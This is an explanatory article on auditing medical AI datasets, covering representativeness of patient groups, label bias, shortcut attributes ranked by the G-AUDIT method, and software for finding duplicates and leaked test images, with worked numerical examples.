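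Some evidence suggests that they do. Alderman and colleagues cite a model for detecting acute kidney injury that did worse for women because its training data had too few of them. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that results were worst for patients under 40 in three public collections of chest X-rays. These patients accounted for 6.3%, 19.1% and 31.8% of the images, and their scores rose with their share, from 0.34 to 0.44 to 0.62.

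That pattern is weaker evidence than it looks because the score is F1, which falls when a disease is rare. F1 combines the share of diseased patients the model finds with the share of its positive results that are correct. A model that correctly classifies 85% of sick people and 85% of healthy people has an F1 of 0.85 if half of them are sick, but 0.53 if a tenth are. Younger people tend to have fewer chest diseases, so their scores could be lower even if the model read their X-rays equally well.

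Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Representativity*, tested the effect of skin type more directly. They trained five models on HAM10000, about 10,000 skin images from Austria and Australia in which light skin outnumbers dark by roughly 20 to 1, and tested them on 167 images from Bogotá, Colombia. All five detected a smaller share of the malignant lesions on skin of types IV to VI than on types II and III. These results are not independent, because all five models were tested on the same 167 images. If half of the images were malignant and the two groups were equal in size, each would have about 42 malignant cases, which gives a margin of error of roughly 11 points. The researchers also note that lesions on darker-skinned people often appear on the palms and soles, so lesion location may explain part of the gap.

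The number of studies in a review of this literature can overstate the evidence. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems* (Ojukwu, Mamah and colleagues, 2026) included 27 studies and concluded that several found worse performance for minority patients. But some of the 27 studied waiting times in emergency departments or access to prostate scans, and did not test an AI model.

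In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested whether a group's share of the training data matters by changing that share and keeping everything else the same. They used chest X-rays and skin images, among other data. They started with a model that had already learned the task, then continued its training on 11 versions of the dataset, all the same size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They repeated this for several attributes.

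In chest X-rays, the model detected fluid around the lungs equally well in older people whatever their share of the extra training data, even when it included none. In HAM10000, the model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one of the collection's sources when the extra training left that source out. The effect of a group's share did not reliably depend on how rare the group was in the earlier training or how badly the model did on it at first.

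Alloula and colleagues think that the effect depends on how differently the model represents the two groups internally. If it represents X-rays of old and young people similarly, what it learns from one group carries over to the other. If they are right, a developer could predict which groups need more data before paying to collect it. However, their starting model was trained on a random sample of the whole dataset, so even the "0%" versions had already been trained on some patients from the group. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a model performs on a group that is completely absent from its training data.

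Counts may also lead reviewers to the wrong gap in the training data. Dermatology models often do badly in clinics that serve darker-skinned patients, and many researchers blame the lack of dark skin in the training data. But these clinics also see more eczema and infections and less cancer. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to separate the two explanations. Their cancer-trained model had a balanced accuracy of 0.62 on familiar diseases and 0.21 on a collection of mostly non-cancerous conditions, where guessing among the seven categories would give 0.14. On a separate collection with similar diseases across skin types, the gap between the best and worst skin types was 0.10 to 0.18 for the four models they tested. One model did worst on the lightest skin and another on the darkest.

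Kunwor and colleagues conclude that the mix of diseases matters more than skin type, as Rikhye and colleagues had found in 2025 with private data from an online dermatology service. The drop from 0.62 to 0.21 is very large, so the evidence that disease mix matters is solid. The effect of skin type could be nearly zero or quite large, because each skin-type group had only 55 to 77 test images. The gap between the best and worst of three groups also can't be negative, so chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.10 even if a model were 65% accurate for every group.

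### When the numbers balance and the gap remains

A dataset can include plenty of patients from every group, and a model trained on it can still treat one group worse, because the labels may mean different things in different groups. Alderman and colleagues describe a well-known example from a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues. US health systems used an algorithm to decide which patients should get extra help. Its developers wanted to predict how much care people needed, but they trained it to predict how much their care had cost. Less money had been spent on Black patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were.

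An invented example shows why a representativeness review could miss this. Suppose a dataset has 500 patients from each of two groups, and 100 people in each group are seriously ill. In group A, all 100 had expensive treatment. In group B, 50 did, and the other 50 couldn't get to a specialist, so their costs were low. Nobody else had high costs. A model that perfectly predicts high costs would select 100 people from group A and 50 from group B, missing the 50 seriously ill people who couldn't get to a specialist.

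The patient counts are balanced, and the model finds 100% of the high-cost patients in both groups, but it finds only half of the seriously ill people in group B. Testing by group misses this problem because it uses the same faulty label, cost, as the training. To find it, the reviewer would need a separate measure of illness, such as blood tests or the number of chronic conditions. Collecting data from more group B patients in the same way would not help.

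Later work examines when a model picks up this kind of error from images. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) starts from this equation for a model's prediction:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, a) × p(a | x)

Here x is the image, y is the diagnosis and a is the patient's group. The prediction is an average of the answers that would suit each group, weighted by how likely the patient is to belong to that group. If the image reveals the group, nearly all the weight goes to that group's answer, and the model can learn a separate rule for the group. If doctors have often missed the disease in that group, the rule will include their mistakes. If the image gives no clue about the group, the model can't apply a separate rule.

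Some medical images reveal a patient's group much more clearly than others. The primer reports training models to identify patients' groups from images in 11 combinations of dataset and attribute, with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.99. The same faulty labelling could therefore harm a group more in one kind of scan than in another, and a count of patients can't show where the harm would be greater.

Measurements can also be less accurate for some groups. Pulse oximeters, for example, tend to read too high in dark-skinned patients, so a dataset with thousands of these patients would contain thousands of such errors.

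Disease rates may also differ between groups. In the heart ultrasound collection that Feeney and colleagues reviewed, 41% of the scans from Black patients showed no aortic stenosis, compared with 18% of those from white patients. Reviewers who counted only patients would miss this difference, but they could see it in a table of labels by group.

### Is representation the first duty of a dataset?

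Gröger and colleagues found that new skin datasets mostly repeat what earlier ones contain. They want researchers to use counts like theirs to decide which missing images to collect next, such as those of nail diseases and childhood skin conditions on dark skin. The STANDING Together recommendations also strongly emphasize describing who is in a dataset and who is missing. The case for this is strong because nobody can measure a model's performance in a group with no patients in the data, and groups left out of the data often already have worse care.

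Morales-Forero and colleagues think claims of representativeness can mislead. The 20 to 1 ratio in HAM10000 is close to the 22 to 1 they cite for its source population, so the dataset is representative by one common definition. Models trained on it still did worse on darker skin in Colombia. The researchers would judge a model by how well it predicts for each group where doctors will use it, rather than by the make-up of its training data.

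Part of this disagreement is about what "representative" means. A representative dataset can be a miniature of the population, with every group in its true proportion, or it can have enough patients from every group, including rare ones. Morales-Forero and colleagues trace both meanings to work by the statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller from 1979 and 1980. The second meaning is more useful for testing a model. In a miniature with 1,000 diseased patients and a 22 to 1 ratio between two groups, only 43 patients would come from the smaller group, so its results would have a margin of error of about 11 points. A test set should therefore include small groups at more than their share of the population, and researchers can reweight the results to get an accurate overall figure.

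The disagreement is mainly about training data. Experiments by Alloula and colleagues suggest that adding patients from a group improves the model for some groups but not others, which would mean developers can't rely on patient counts alone to decide what to collect. It makes sense to insist on enough patients from every group for testing, and to run a small experiment before spending heavily on more patients from a group for training.

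### Faults that reviews by patient group miss

Representativeness reviews usually sort patients by age, sex and race, so they can't detect a confounder tied to the equipment, the site or the way staff work. Suppose half of the patients in every cell of the two-scanner hospital's table are women, so the dataset has 500 women and 500 men. A model that calls every image from scanner A diseased has a sensitivity of 80% for both sexes. The dataset passes every step of the review, even though the model uses only the scanner to make its predictions.

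Such faults are not rare. A software audit of likely shortcuts ranked equipment attributes above patient attributes, and the source of the image affected the results in the skin images that Alloula and colleagues used. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a model trained on 178,684 chest X-rays to detect enlarged hearts. The usual comparison by recorded attributes showed only slight differences, so the researchers used software to group the images by appearance and look for patients whom no recorded attribute identifies.

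A reviewer could find the fault by treating the scanner as another group and comparing the rule's sensitivity, which is 100% on scanner A and 0% on scanner B because the rule calls everyone on B healthy. Comparing accuracy would not reveal the fault, since the rule is equally accurate on both scanners. This works only if somebody recorded the scanner and the reviewer thought to group patients by it.

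## How can software rank the attributes a model may use as shortcuts?

Software can compare every recorded attribute with the label, including those nobody suspects, and check whether a model could detect that attribute in the record. G-AUDIT (Generalized Attribute Utility and Detectability-Induced bias Testing) does both. Drenkow and colleagues, at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, released it as a preprint in 2025, and *npj Digital Medicine* published it in 2026, ICT&health reports. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for images, and G-AUDIT extends it to text and tables.

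An auditor needs the records, their labels and a table of attributes, and then works through these steps:

1. Compute each attribute's utility, which is how much the attribute alone tells about the label.
2. Train a program to read each attribute from the record, using cross-validation, so that every guess comes from a program that never trained on that record.
3. Compare the guesses with the true values to get the attribute's detectability.
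4. Plot detectability against utility, with one point for each attribute.
5. Optionally, plant an artificial marker in the records to estimate how much AUC a model could lose by relying on an attribute with a given utility.

An attribute can become a shortcut only if it predicts the diagnosis and can be detected in the image. If the scanner predicts the diagnosis but leaves no trace in the image, a model that receives only the image can't use it. An obvious trace doesn't improve the model's predictions if both machines image the same proportion of sick patients. The points with high scores on both axes are the ones to worry about.

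### Utility in the two-scanner hospital

G-AUDIT measures utility as mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about one thing from knowing another. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. In the two-scanner hospital, 500 of the 1,000 patients are diseased, so the uncertainty about a random patient's diagnosis is exactly one bit. If we learn that the patient was on scanner A, the chance of disease rises to 80%, and the remaining uncertainty is

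−0.8 × log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 = 0.722 bits.

Scanner B, with 20% diseased, gives the same figure. The utility of the scanner is therefore 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. The calculation uses only the table of counts from the first section, so nobody has to open an image.

Utility rises slowly at first as the table becomes more lopsided, so even small values are worth checking. In the next table, the share of diseased patients on scanner A equals the share of healthy patients on scanner B.

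| Diseased on A, healthy on B | Utility of the scanner |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 60% | 0.029 bits |
| 70% | 0.119 bits |
| 80% | 0.278 bits |
| 90% | 0.531 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit |

The split of 62.5% to 37.5% that biased the photoacoustic models of Bender and colleagues is worth only 0.046 bits.

Raw mutual information also overrates attributes with many distinct values, which Drenkow and colleagues correct for. Every patient has a different record number, so the number perfectly determines the diagnosis within the dataset and would score a full bit, even though it is useless for new patients. Their version rescales the score and subtracts the amount expected by chance, given the number of categories. The record number then scores about 0, an attribute that really determines the label scores 1, and the scanner's score stays at almost exactly 0.278.

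### Detectability within each diagnosis

Suppose a hospital made half of its scans on each of two scanners, and a program identifies the scanner correctly from 95% of the images. The uncertainty about the scanner is one bit before the program guesses and 0.286 bits afterwards. The detectability is the difference, 0.714 bits.

This figure can mislead when the disease itself changes the image. If the two scanners produced identical images but the program could recognise the disease perfectly, it would learn to guess "A" for every diseased patient and "B" for every healthy one, because that is right 80% of the time. The guesses would carry 0.278 bits of information about the scanner, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that the scanners leave a visible trace in the images.

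The solution is to measure detectability separately among diseased and healthy patients. Of the 500 diseased patients, 400 were imaged on scanner A, so the uncertainty about which scanner was used is 0.722 bits. The program that only recognises the disease outputs "A" for all 500. It is right 80% of the time, but its output never varies, so it provides no information about the scanner and scores 0. The program that identifies the scanner with 95% accuracy still scores 0.492 of the possible 0.722 bits.

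Pavlak and colleagues tested this by labeling unaltered skin images with a made-up attribute and varying how strongly it was linked to malignancy. When the link was strong, programs "detected" the attribute well above chance. When the researchers measured detectability within each diagnosis, every confidence interval included zero, which is correct because the attribute wasn't in the images.

To test whether a score above zero is real, they swap each record's attribute value with that of a similar record, which breaks any link between the attribute and the image, and recompute the score. They repeat this 1,000 times and count the attribute as visible if the original score is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones.

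In G-AUDIT, the auditor instead trains one program on the diseased patients and another on the healthy ones, so that neither can use the diagnosis as a clue. The preprint then describes pooling the guesses and measuring their information once, which could reintroduce some of the problem. If the images were all identical, the first program would always guess "A" and the second "B", so the pooled guesses would again carry 0.278 bits. Measuring within each diagnosis or giving both scanners equal weight in training avoids this. The error can't be larger than the attribute's utility, so it matters most for attributes that are already suspicious.

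### When the record determines the label

Measuring within each diagnosis is right for an X-ray because the disease shapes the image. In other datasets, the data determines the label, as when an annotator reads a doctor's note and decides whether its wording is disrespectful. Measuring within each label can then show a link that doesn't exist.

Drenkow and colleagues explain this with patients who can die of either injury or disease. Suppose 400 patients fall into four equal groups: 100 have only an injury, 100 have only an infection, 100 have both and 100 have neither. Everyone with at least one of the two dies. Among all 400 patients, knowing whether a patient has an infection doesn't help predict injury, since half of the infected and half of the uninfected are injured. But among the 300 who died, every patient without an infection must have been injured. If the record shows infections,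 a program trained only on the dead could use them to partly detect injuries, and infection would score about 0.25 bits. Statisticians call a result with two separate causes, such as death here, a collider.

The auditor therefore has to decide which way the influence runs before choosing a method. If that is unclear, Drenkow and colleagues recommend measuring both ways and comparing the results.

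### Turning bits into a possible loss of AUC

It is hard to tell how much harm an attribute with a utility of 0.05 could do. Drenkow and colleagues found that utility scores are hard to compare between datasets, so they set no threshold above which an attribute counts as dangerous. An optional last step in their method translates utility into a loss of AUC.

The auditor invents an attribute and gives it a trace that no model could overlook, such as a watermark in a fixed place on an image, an extra word in a text or an extra column in a table. The attribute matches the label in every record at first, and the auditor then reverses it in randomly chosen records. Utility falls as the auditor reverses more records, and reaches zero when the attribute is wrong in half of all records.

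At each level of utility, the auditor trains a model on the medical task and evaluates it on two versions of the test data. In the first, the marker is linked to the label as strongly as in training. In the second, every healthy patient has the marker and no diseased patient does. The drop in AUC from the first version to the second is the estimated worst-case drop for an attribute with that utility.

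In the two-scanner hospital, the auditor would put the marker on 400 diseased and 100 healthy patients to match the scanner's 0.278 bits. A model that used only the marker would have an AUC of 0.80 on the first version and 0 on the second, a loss of 0.80. At a hospital with a single scanner, the same model would have an AUC of 0.5, a loss of 0.30. Most hospitals would see a much smaller loss than the worst case, because links between equipment and disease usually weaken or vanish at a new site and rarely reverse completely. A model that had also learned to recognise the disease would lose less in both cases.

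The researchers call the result an approximate upper bound because a planted marker is perfectly detectable, unlike most real attributes. But the bound depends on the kind of model the auditor trains, and a different kind might rely on the marker more heavily.

An auditor can also compute the scanner's utility in a test set to check that it is low enough for the test to expose the shortcut.

### Tests with planted faults

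The strongest evidence for the method comes from tests in which the researchers planted faults and so knew the right answers. Pavlak and colleagues used HAM10000, the skin-image collection that Morales-Forero and colleagues also studied. Pavlak's team removed repeated images of the same lesion, which left 7,387 of the 10,015 images.

In one experiment, researchers compressed 1,000 of the images enough to leave visible damage and made malignant images increasingly likely to be among them. They then tested the models on images where only the benign lesions had the damage. As utility (how well the damage predicted malignancy) rose, the models' AUC fell below 0.5, meaning they tended to rank benign lesions as more suspicious than malignant ones.

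Another experiment tested how faint a trace the method can detect. The team added random noise to images and reduced it step by step until people could no longer see it. At a noise level (standard deviation) of 0.05 or more, programs identified the altered images perfectly. At 0.01 their AUC was 0.71, and the noise was still detectable by the shuffle test. At 0.001 the AUC was 0.53, close to chance, and the test correctly found no detectable signal. Measuring within each diagnosis therefore reduced the method's sensitivity only slightly.

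To test whether the two scores predict harm, the team planted several kinds of artifact and varied how strongly each was linked to malignancy, giving 36 combinations. The shuffle test detected 32 of them. The four it missed all involved very light compression, which changed the models' AUC by only 0.0003 on average. The loss of AUC grew with utility. Among artifacts with the same utility, the more detectable ones tended to do more damage (Kendall's tau of 0.72 to 0.80, where 1 means identical rankings). These results support sorting attributes by utility first and then by detectability.

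These results come from one collection of images and from artifacts that the researchers designed. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) offers some support from outside medicine. It reports that image models trained on data with a stronger correlation between compression and content became more sensitive to traces of how an image was made, including traces other than compression. If that holds for medical images, a bound calculated for one planted marker could understate the damage from a real dataset, where several such traces occur together.

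Pavlak and colleagues finally ran the audit on the real attributes of HAM10000, excluding age, sex and location on the body because doctors consider them relevant to the diagnosis. Of the remaining four, the source of the image ranked highest, followed by skin type, the presence of a ruler and the presence of ink that doctors use to mark the skin. ICT&health gives a typical example of how an attribute becomes linked to a diagnosis, in which one clinic regularly put rulers in its photographs to track the growth of lesions. Although ink ranked last here, it can still cause errors elsewhere. In an earlier case that The Jerusalem Post describes, a model produced 40% more false positives on skin with such markings.

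### Skin images

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to three medical datasets, starting with ISIC 2019. They sorted ages into five-year bands and grouped the years and image sizes similarly. Before the audit, they shrank or cropped every image to 224 by 224 pixels. The table's last column gives the F1 score of the programs that read each attribute, averaged over the attribute's categories.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability | F1 |
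|---|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 | 0.952 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 | 0.918 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 | 0.510 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 | 0.292 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 | 0.288 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 | 0.736 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 | 0.538 |

The top three attributes (image height, image width and year) describe how the images were made, and they rank above the patient attributes that reviewers usually check. The Jerusalem Post names the same three in its account of the published study. The researchers think height and width stand in for the type of camera or the clinic. The year may do so too, in which case the three scores probably measure the same shortcut.

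Programs could identify an image's original height even after the researchers had made all the images the same size, probably because shrinking a large photograph leaves different traces than shrinking a small one. Making the images uniform had also failed to remove the cues from the knee X-rays.

The F1 column shows why G-AUDIT doesn't rely on ordinary accuracy scores. Sex has a much higher F1 than image width, but it has only two categories, so random guesses would be right about half the time. If men and women were equally common and the program were right for 73.6% of each, its guesses would carry 0.167 bits of information about sex, which is almost exactly the detectability in the table. Width has many categories, and the average F1 weights rare and common ones equally, so a program can do badly on a few unusual sizes and still provide a lot of information about most images.

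A utility of 0.052 may be enough to cause bias, even though it looks negligible. In the two-scanner hospital, we would get this value if 63% of the malignant cases and 37% of the benign ones came from the same machine. That split is slightly more lopsided than the one at which Bender and colleagues saw bias, although the comparison is rough because year has more than two values. With the planted marker, the worst-case drop in AUC at this utility was about 0.2.

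With seven attributes, two labels and three rounds of cross-validation, an audit like this takes 42 training runs of a fairly small network. Drenkow and colleagues expect computing requirements to need more thought as datasets and lists of attributes grow.

### Doctors' notes

The second dataset has 5,201 short extracts from medical records at Johns Hopkins. Each contains a word that can suggest a low opinion of the patient, along with the ten words before it and the ten after it. For example, a doctor who writes that a patient "claims" to brush twice a day may be expressing doubt, but a note about insurance claims is neutral. Annotators labelled the extracts for three tasks, one on doubts about the patient's credibility, one on compliance with medical advice, and one on appearance or demeanour. The attributes were the patient's race and sex and the clinical specialty.

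For compliance and appearance, specialty had a higher utility than race or sex. A model could therefore learn to associate the wording of one department's notes with stigmatising language, and apply that association to every note from the department. That would still affect some groups more than others, because all of the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

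It isn't obvious whether the text or the label comes first here, so the researchers measured detectability both ways and found small differences. In the credibility task, no attribute had much utility, but sex was easier to detect than any other attribute in the three tasks. This matches an earlier study of the same notes, in which sex in the credibility task was the only demographic attribute that researchers could recover from the trained models better than a baseline. The agreement is encouraging, although the two studies share some researchers.

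In the notes, the distinction between a real link and a shortcut is also less clear. Researchers have found that doctors use stigmatising language more often about Black patients, so a link between race and the label may be real. But if the aim is to measure how common such language is, a model that uses race as a clue would build that link into the result. Drenkow and colleagues argue that models for this purpose shouldn't use demographics at all.

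### Intensive care

The third audit used MIMIC-III records to predict which intensive-care patients would die. The 34,386 records have 40 features from the first 24 hours of care, such as treatments, insurance type and whether staff recorded a particular measurement. The attributes are columns in the model's input table, so the model can often detect them easily. For example, a missing temperature appears as a negative number.

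Missing values made up a large share of the most detectable attributes. This could be a serious problem, since staff may skip a test for reasons that vary between hospitals, such as a local rule about when to order it. A model that learned to treat a missing result as a sign of low or high risk would make errors at hospitals with a different rule.

The team measured detectability with six kinds of program, from a simple decision tree to a neural network, and compared the results with a test of a trained mortality model. In that test, called SPLIT, researchers freeze the model, replace its last layer and train only the new layer to predict the attribute. If the new layer predicts it well, the model's internal numbers contain information about the attribute. The rank correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.75 to 0.92, depending on the kind of program. This is good evidence that auditors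 can partly predict what a model will encode before anyone trains it, but it comes from one dataset and one kind of mortality model.

The results varied between the six programs, and differences in how well they predicted deaths did not always explain why. Drenkow and colleagues therefore suggest using several programs of different complexity. Based on the planted marker, the attributes with the highest utility could lower an average model's AUC by up to 0.2.

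### What auditors have to supply themselves

G-AUDIT can rank only attributes that somebody has recorded. Pavlak and colleagues could rank rulers and ink in HAM10000 only because another team had already labelled which images contained them. If the two-scanner hospital had deleted the scanner's name, the audit would give age and sex low scores, and a careless reader might conclude that the dataset was clean. Finding a fault that nobody recorded requires other methods, some of which start from a trained model.

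Missing attributes cause a related problem. In the skin analysis, the researchers excluded every image with any missing attribute, and the preprint doesn't report how many of the 25,331 images remained. Clinics differ in what they record, so this rule could remove most of one clinic's images and hide the difference an auditor wants to find. It would be safer to treat "missing" as a value like any other, as the team did for intensive care.

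The preprint also doesn't mention removing repeated images of the same lesion from ISIC 2019, a step the 2023 study took for HAM10000. Any repeats left in could leak between the training and test sets and make age and sex seem easier to detect than they are.

Real causes of disease, such as age in the skin images, also score high. In intensive care, some of the most detectable attributes were ventilators and drugs that raise blood pressure, which doctors give to the sickest patients. These treatments are reasonable signs of danger unless hospitals differ in how readily they start them. The audit doesn't measure that, so a doctor has to judge whether a model that uses them is taking a shortcut.

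A low score needs as careful a reading as a high one, because a model can still fail for a small group. Suppose the two-scanner hospital had only 10 patients with dark skin among its 1,000, and all 10 were diseased. The link between skin colour and disease would be perfect within that group, but the utility of skin colour would be only 0.010 bits, because it helps with so few patients. If five of the 10 were diseased, the utility would be zero. A model could fail for all 10 in either case. The score of 0.000 for skin colour in ISIC 2019 therefore means that skin colour doesn't help to predict malignancy in those images, not that a model will work equally well on all skin colours. An auditor also can't assume that a ranking from one dataset holds for another. Skin type ranked second of four attributes in HAM10000, even though ISIC 2019 includes the HAM10000 images.

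G-AUDIT scores one attribute at a time, so it can also miss attributes that reveal the diagnosis only in combination. In the earlier example of scanners that switch between sick and healthy patients at midday, scanner and time of day would each have a utility of zero, but together they would have a utility of one bit. An auditor can add a combined attribute with four values, such as "scanner A, morning". This works for a few likely pairs, but testing all 780 pairs of the 40 intensive-care features would require training thousands of programs.

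Relying on a single method is also risky. *SHORTKIT-ML* compared 12 ways of detecting shortcuts in the internal representations of trained models, using artificial data in which the right answer was known. Three methods found a shortcut where there was none. Requiring at least seven to agree removed these false alarms but would have missed the weakest planted shortcut, which only five detected. G-AUDIT wasn't one of the 12, and it works on datasets instead of trained models, but an auditor should be similarly cautious about acting on one ranking.

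### Would it have caught the famous confounders?

Drenkow and colleagues write that their procedure, G-AUDIT, "would automatically and more efficiently enable detection" of faults such as watermarks in X-rays and chest drains in pneumothorax images before training. They didn't run it on datasets with those faults to test this.

The claim is plausible for the pneumonia X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH, because the hospital was recorded for every image. The counts that Zech and colleagues published are enough to calculate the hospital's utility. Uncertainty about whether a random image showed pneumonia was 0.478 bits, and knowing the hospital removed 0.155 bits, or about a third. Zech and colleagues also showed that a model could identify the hospital almost perfectly. G-AUDIT would very probably have put the hospital near the top of its list.

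This method is much less convincing for the researchers' two examples, chest drains and the markers in the corner of an image. ChestXray14 has no column for either, so somebody would first have had to notice them and label thousands of X-rays. By then the software would only be measuring the size of a problem that a person had already found.

The three audits of real data also did not show that the flagged attributes cause harm. Domain experts confirmed that these attributes were plausible shortcuts, and the planted marker gave an estimate of how much they could reduce a model's performance. But the researchers did not train a skin-cancer model on ISIC 2019 and show that it lost accuracy at a new clinic because of the year or the image size. To do that, they would need images from clinics where the same cameras photograph a different mix of patients.

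## How can software find duplicates, leaked patients and wrong labels?

G-AUDIT, the software that ranks attributes, doesn't check whether a dataset's labels are correct or whether the same patient appears in both the training and test sets. Other software looks for these faults by comparing records with one another, or labels with a model's predictions. This software is good at finding copies of an image, poor at finding different images of one patient, and unreliable at finding wrong labels.

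### Exact copies

The simplest check gives every file a hash, a short code calculated from the file's entire contents. Identical files have the same hash and different files almost never do, so a program can quickly find every exact copy in a large collection. The same method finds repeated rows in a table, such as the repeated patients in the Kaggle stroke and diabetes data. But even the smallest change to a file gives it a different hash, so this check misses copies of a scan that have been cropped, rotated or saved again at lower quality.

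In *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images*, Bachir, Nawathey and colleagues (2026) used hashes to look for duplicates among 2,000 brain images from Kaggle, which came with labels for five rare neurological diseases. They found 12 duplicates, some of them spread across the dataset's ready-made training, validation and test folders. After removing the duplicates, they used Google's AutoML service, which builds models without any programming, to split the other 1,988 images at random and train a model. The model classified all 200 test images correctly.

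The researchers don't treat this as evidence that the model can diagnose anyone. The dataset has no patient identifiers, and its documentation doesn't say how many people the images came from. An MRI exam produces many slices through the head, and neighbouring slices look alike but have different hashes.

The random split put about 80% of the images in the training set. If every patient had two images, the other image of a test patient would have an 80% chance of being in the training set. With three images per patient, the chance that at least one of the other two was there would be 96% (1 − 0.2²), and with five images per patient, the chance of at least one match would be 99.8%. The model could then have scored 200 out of 200 partly by recognising patients from its training set.

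### Altered copies

A perceptual hash is a code that changes little when an image changes slightly. In a simple version, the program shrinks each image to 8 by 8 grey squares and records whether each square is brighter than the average, which gives a code of 64 ones and zeros. Saving the image again changes few of these digits, so the program treats two images as likely copies if their codes are nearly the same. Mirroring an image rearranges the squares and changes the code, so the program can miss a mirrored copy unless it also compares mirrored and rotated versions.

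Char, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *From benchmark to user*, audited their own prototype for detecting six conditions, such as tooth decay and ulcers, in photographs of the mouth. The dataset had 7,000 training, 1,500 validation and 1,500 test images. They shrank every photograph to 32 by 32 grey pixels and compared each test image with every training image in eight orientations (four rotations, each with and without mirroring). They then checked the close matches at full resolution.

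Of the 1,500 test images, 259 (17%) had a near-copy in the training set. A program that did not rotate or mirror images would have found only 124 of these, fewer than half. The team calls 259 a lower bound. Adjusting for brightness and contrast produced another 163 possible pairs, but there was no clear cutoff between these and images that merely looked alike.

Char and colleagues also list mistakes in their own audit. Errors in a perceptual hash cancelled each other out, and a programming error skipped the check for mirrored images. They calibrated a geometric estimate against the wrong baseline, and an early result from three random control sets disappeared when they used more. A skipped check can go unnoticed because it finds no duplicates, which is also the result a working check would give on a clean dataset. An auditor can guard against this by planting a few altered copies and confirming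 that the software finds them.

Removing the 259 duplicated images from the test set barely changed the model's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a model locates and names the marked conditions. It went from 0.771 to 0.772, but the experiment could reliably detect only changes of 0.011 or more. The team didn't retrain the model, so the experiment also doesn't show how it would have scored if it had never trained on the copies.

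The labels may explain this. Only 57 of the 259 pairs (22%) had identical labels on both copies, so a model that had memorised the training label would often be marked wrong on the test copy. In the 139 pairs where the model could have seen the photograph in the same orientation during training, its predictions matched the training copy's labels better than the test copy's. In the other 120, they matched the test copy's labels better, and the team can't explain why. The team also chose this grouping after seeing some of the results, so the explanation is tentative.

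Duplicates can also be used to check the labels. If two copies of a photograph have different labels, at least one set is probably wrong or incomplete. An auditor can find these conflicts without a dentist's help, but needs a dentist to resolve them.

### Comparing learned representations

A more flexible method trains a neural network to judge which images are alike. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits*, call their version SelfClean. It works in four steps:

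1. Train a network on the dataset's images without using the labels. The software makes altered versions of each image, and the network learns to give them all similar outputs. This is called self-supervised learning.
2. Use the network to turn each image into a list of numbers, its representation. Images that look alike to the network get similar lists.
3. Measure the distance between every two representations and sort the pairs from closest to farthest. Likely duplicates come first.
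4. Join the closest images into groups, then the closest groups into larger ones, until everything is connected. Images that join last are the least like the others and may not belong in the dataset, such as a knee X-ray among skin photographs.

To test the method, the researchers planted altered copies in several collections, equal to 5% of the images. Some copies were rotated, mirrored, resized or blurred. Others had watermarks, colour bars or rulers added and were pasted into a collage. The table shows the results for the two medical collections. Average precision is roughly the share of real copies among the pairs an auditor would see while reading down the sorted list.

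| Collection and type of copy | AUC, perceptual hash | AUC, SelfClean | Average precision, perceptual hash | Average precision, SelfClean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, rotated, mirrored or blurred | 0.475 | 0.985 | under 0.1% | 0.4% |
| X-rays, marked and put in a collage | 0.575 | 0.916 | 18.2% | 16.8% |
| Skin, rotated, mirrored or blurred | 0.594 | 0.997 | 0.1% | 50.8% |
| Skin, marked and put in a collage | 0.662 | 0.982 | 15.1% | 48.2% |

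SelfClean has a much higher AUC in every row, but the first row shows why a high AUC isn't enough. A collection of 10,000 images contains about 50 million pairs. With an AUC of 0.985, on average 1.5% of the pairs that aren't copies, or about 750,000, would rank above a real copy. SelfClean probably did worse on X-rays because X-rays of different people look much more alike than photographs of different skin conditions. The perceptual hash had slightly better average precision on the X-ray collages, so it makes sense to run both methods.

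The researchers estimate that reading SelfClean's sorted lists instead of searching at random cuts inspection work by a factor of 5 to 50, depending on the fault and the method of comparison. They applied it to well-known image collections and found problems in up to 16% of a collection's images. *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks* (2023) used the same method on skin-image test sets, again producing a separate sorted list for each kind of fault.

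Sorting by representation can also serve as a first filter. Larson and Leach, who audited the scanned-document collection RVL-CDIP, used a ready-made network to pick the ten training pages most similar to each test page. A second program then matched small details between the two images, and a third compared their text. On 1,472 pairs they had judged by hand, every pair the software called a duplicate was one, but it missed 17% of the real duplicates. It found a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set for 35.2% of the test pages. The rate for the validation set was almost the same (35.4%), which suggests the duplicates are spread evenly through the collection. Splitting it again at random would therefore not help, so the duplicates have to be removed.

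Training text can leak test answers too. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) built a large collection of medical questions and answers for training language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They flagged any training text that shared eight tokens in a row (words or parts of words) with a test question, then lined up the two texts and removed the training text if the two were similar enough. This removed 4,197 of 600,361 texts. Almost all came from public question sets written by people, and only 84 came from the three sets written by a language model.

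### Different images of the same patient

None of these methods reliably shows that two images come from the same person. Char and colleagues state that no method they used can detect the same lesion photographed twice. Representations group images by appearance, so two slices through the middle of two different brains may be closer together than a high slice and a low slice of the same brain. A threshold loose enough to catch all of one patient's slices will also flag many unrelated patients.

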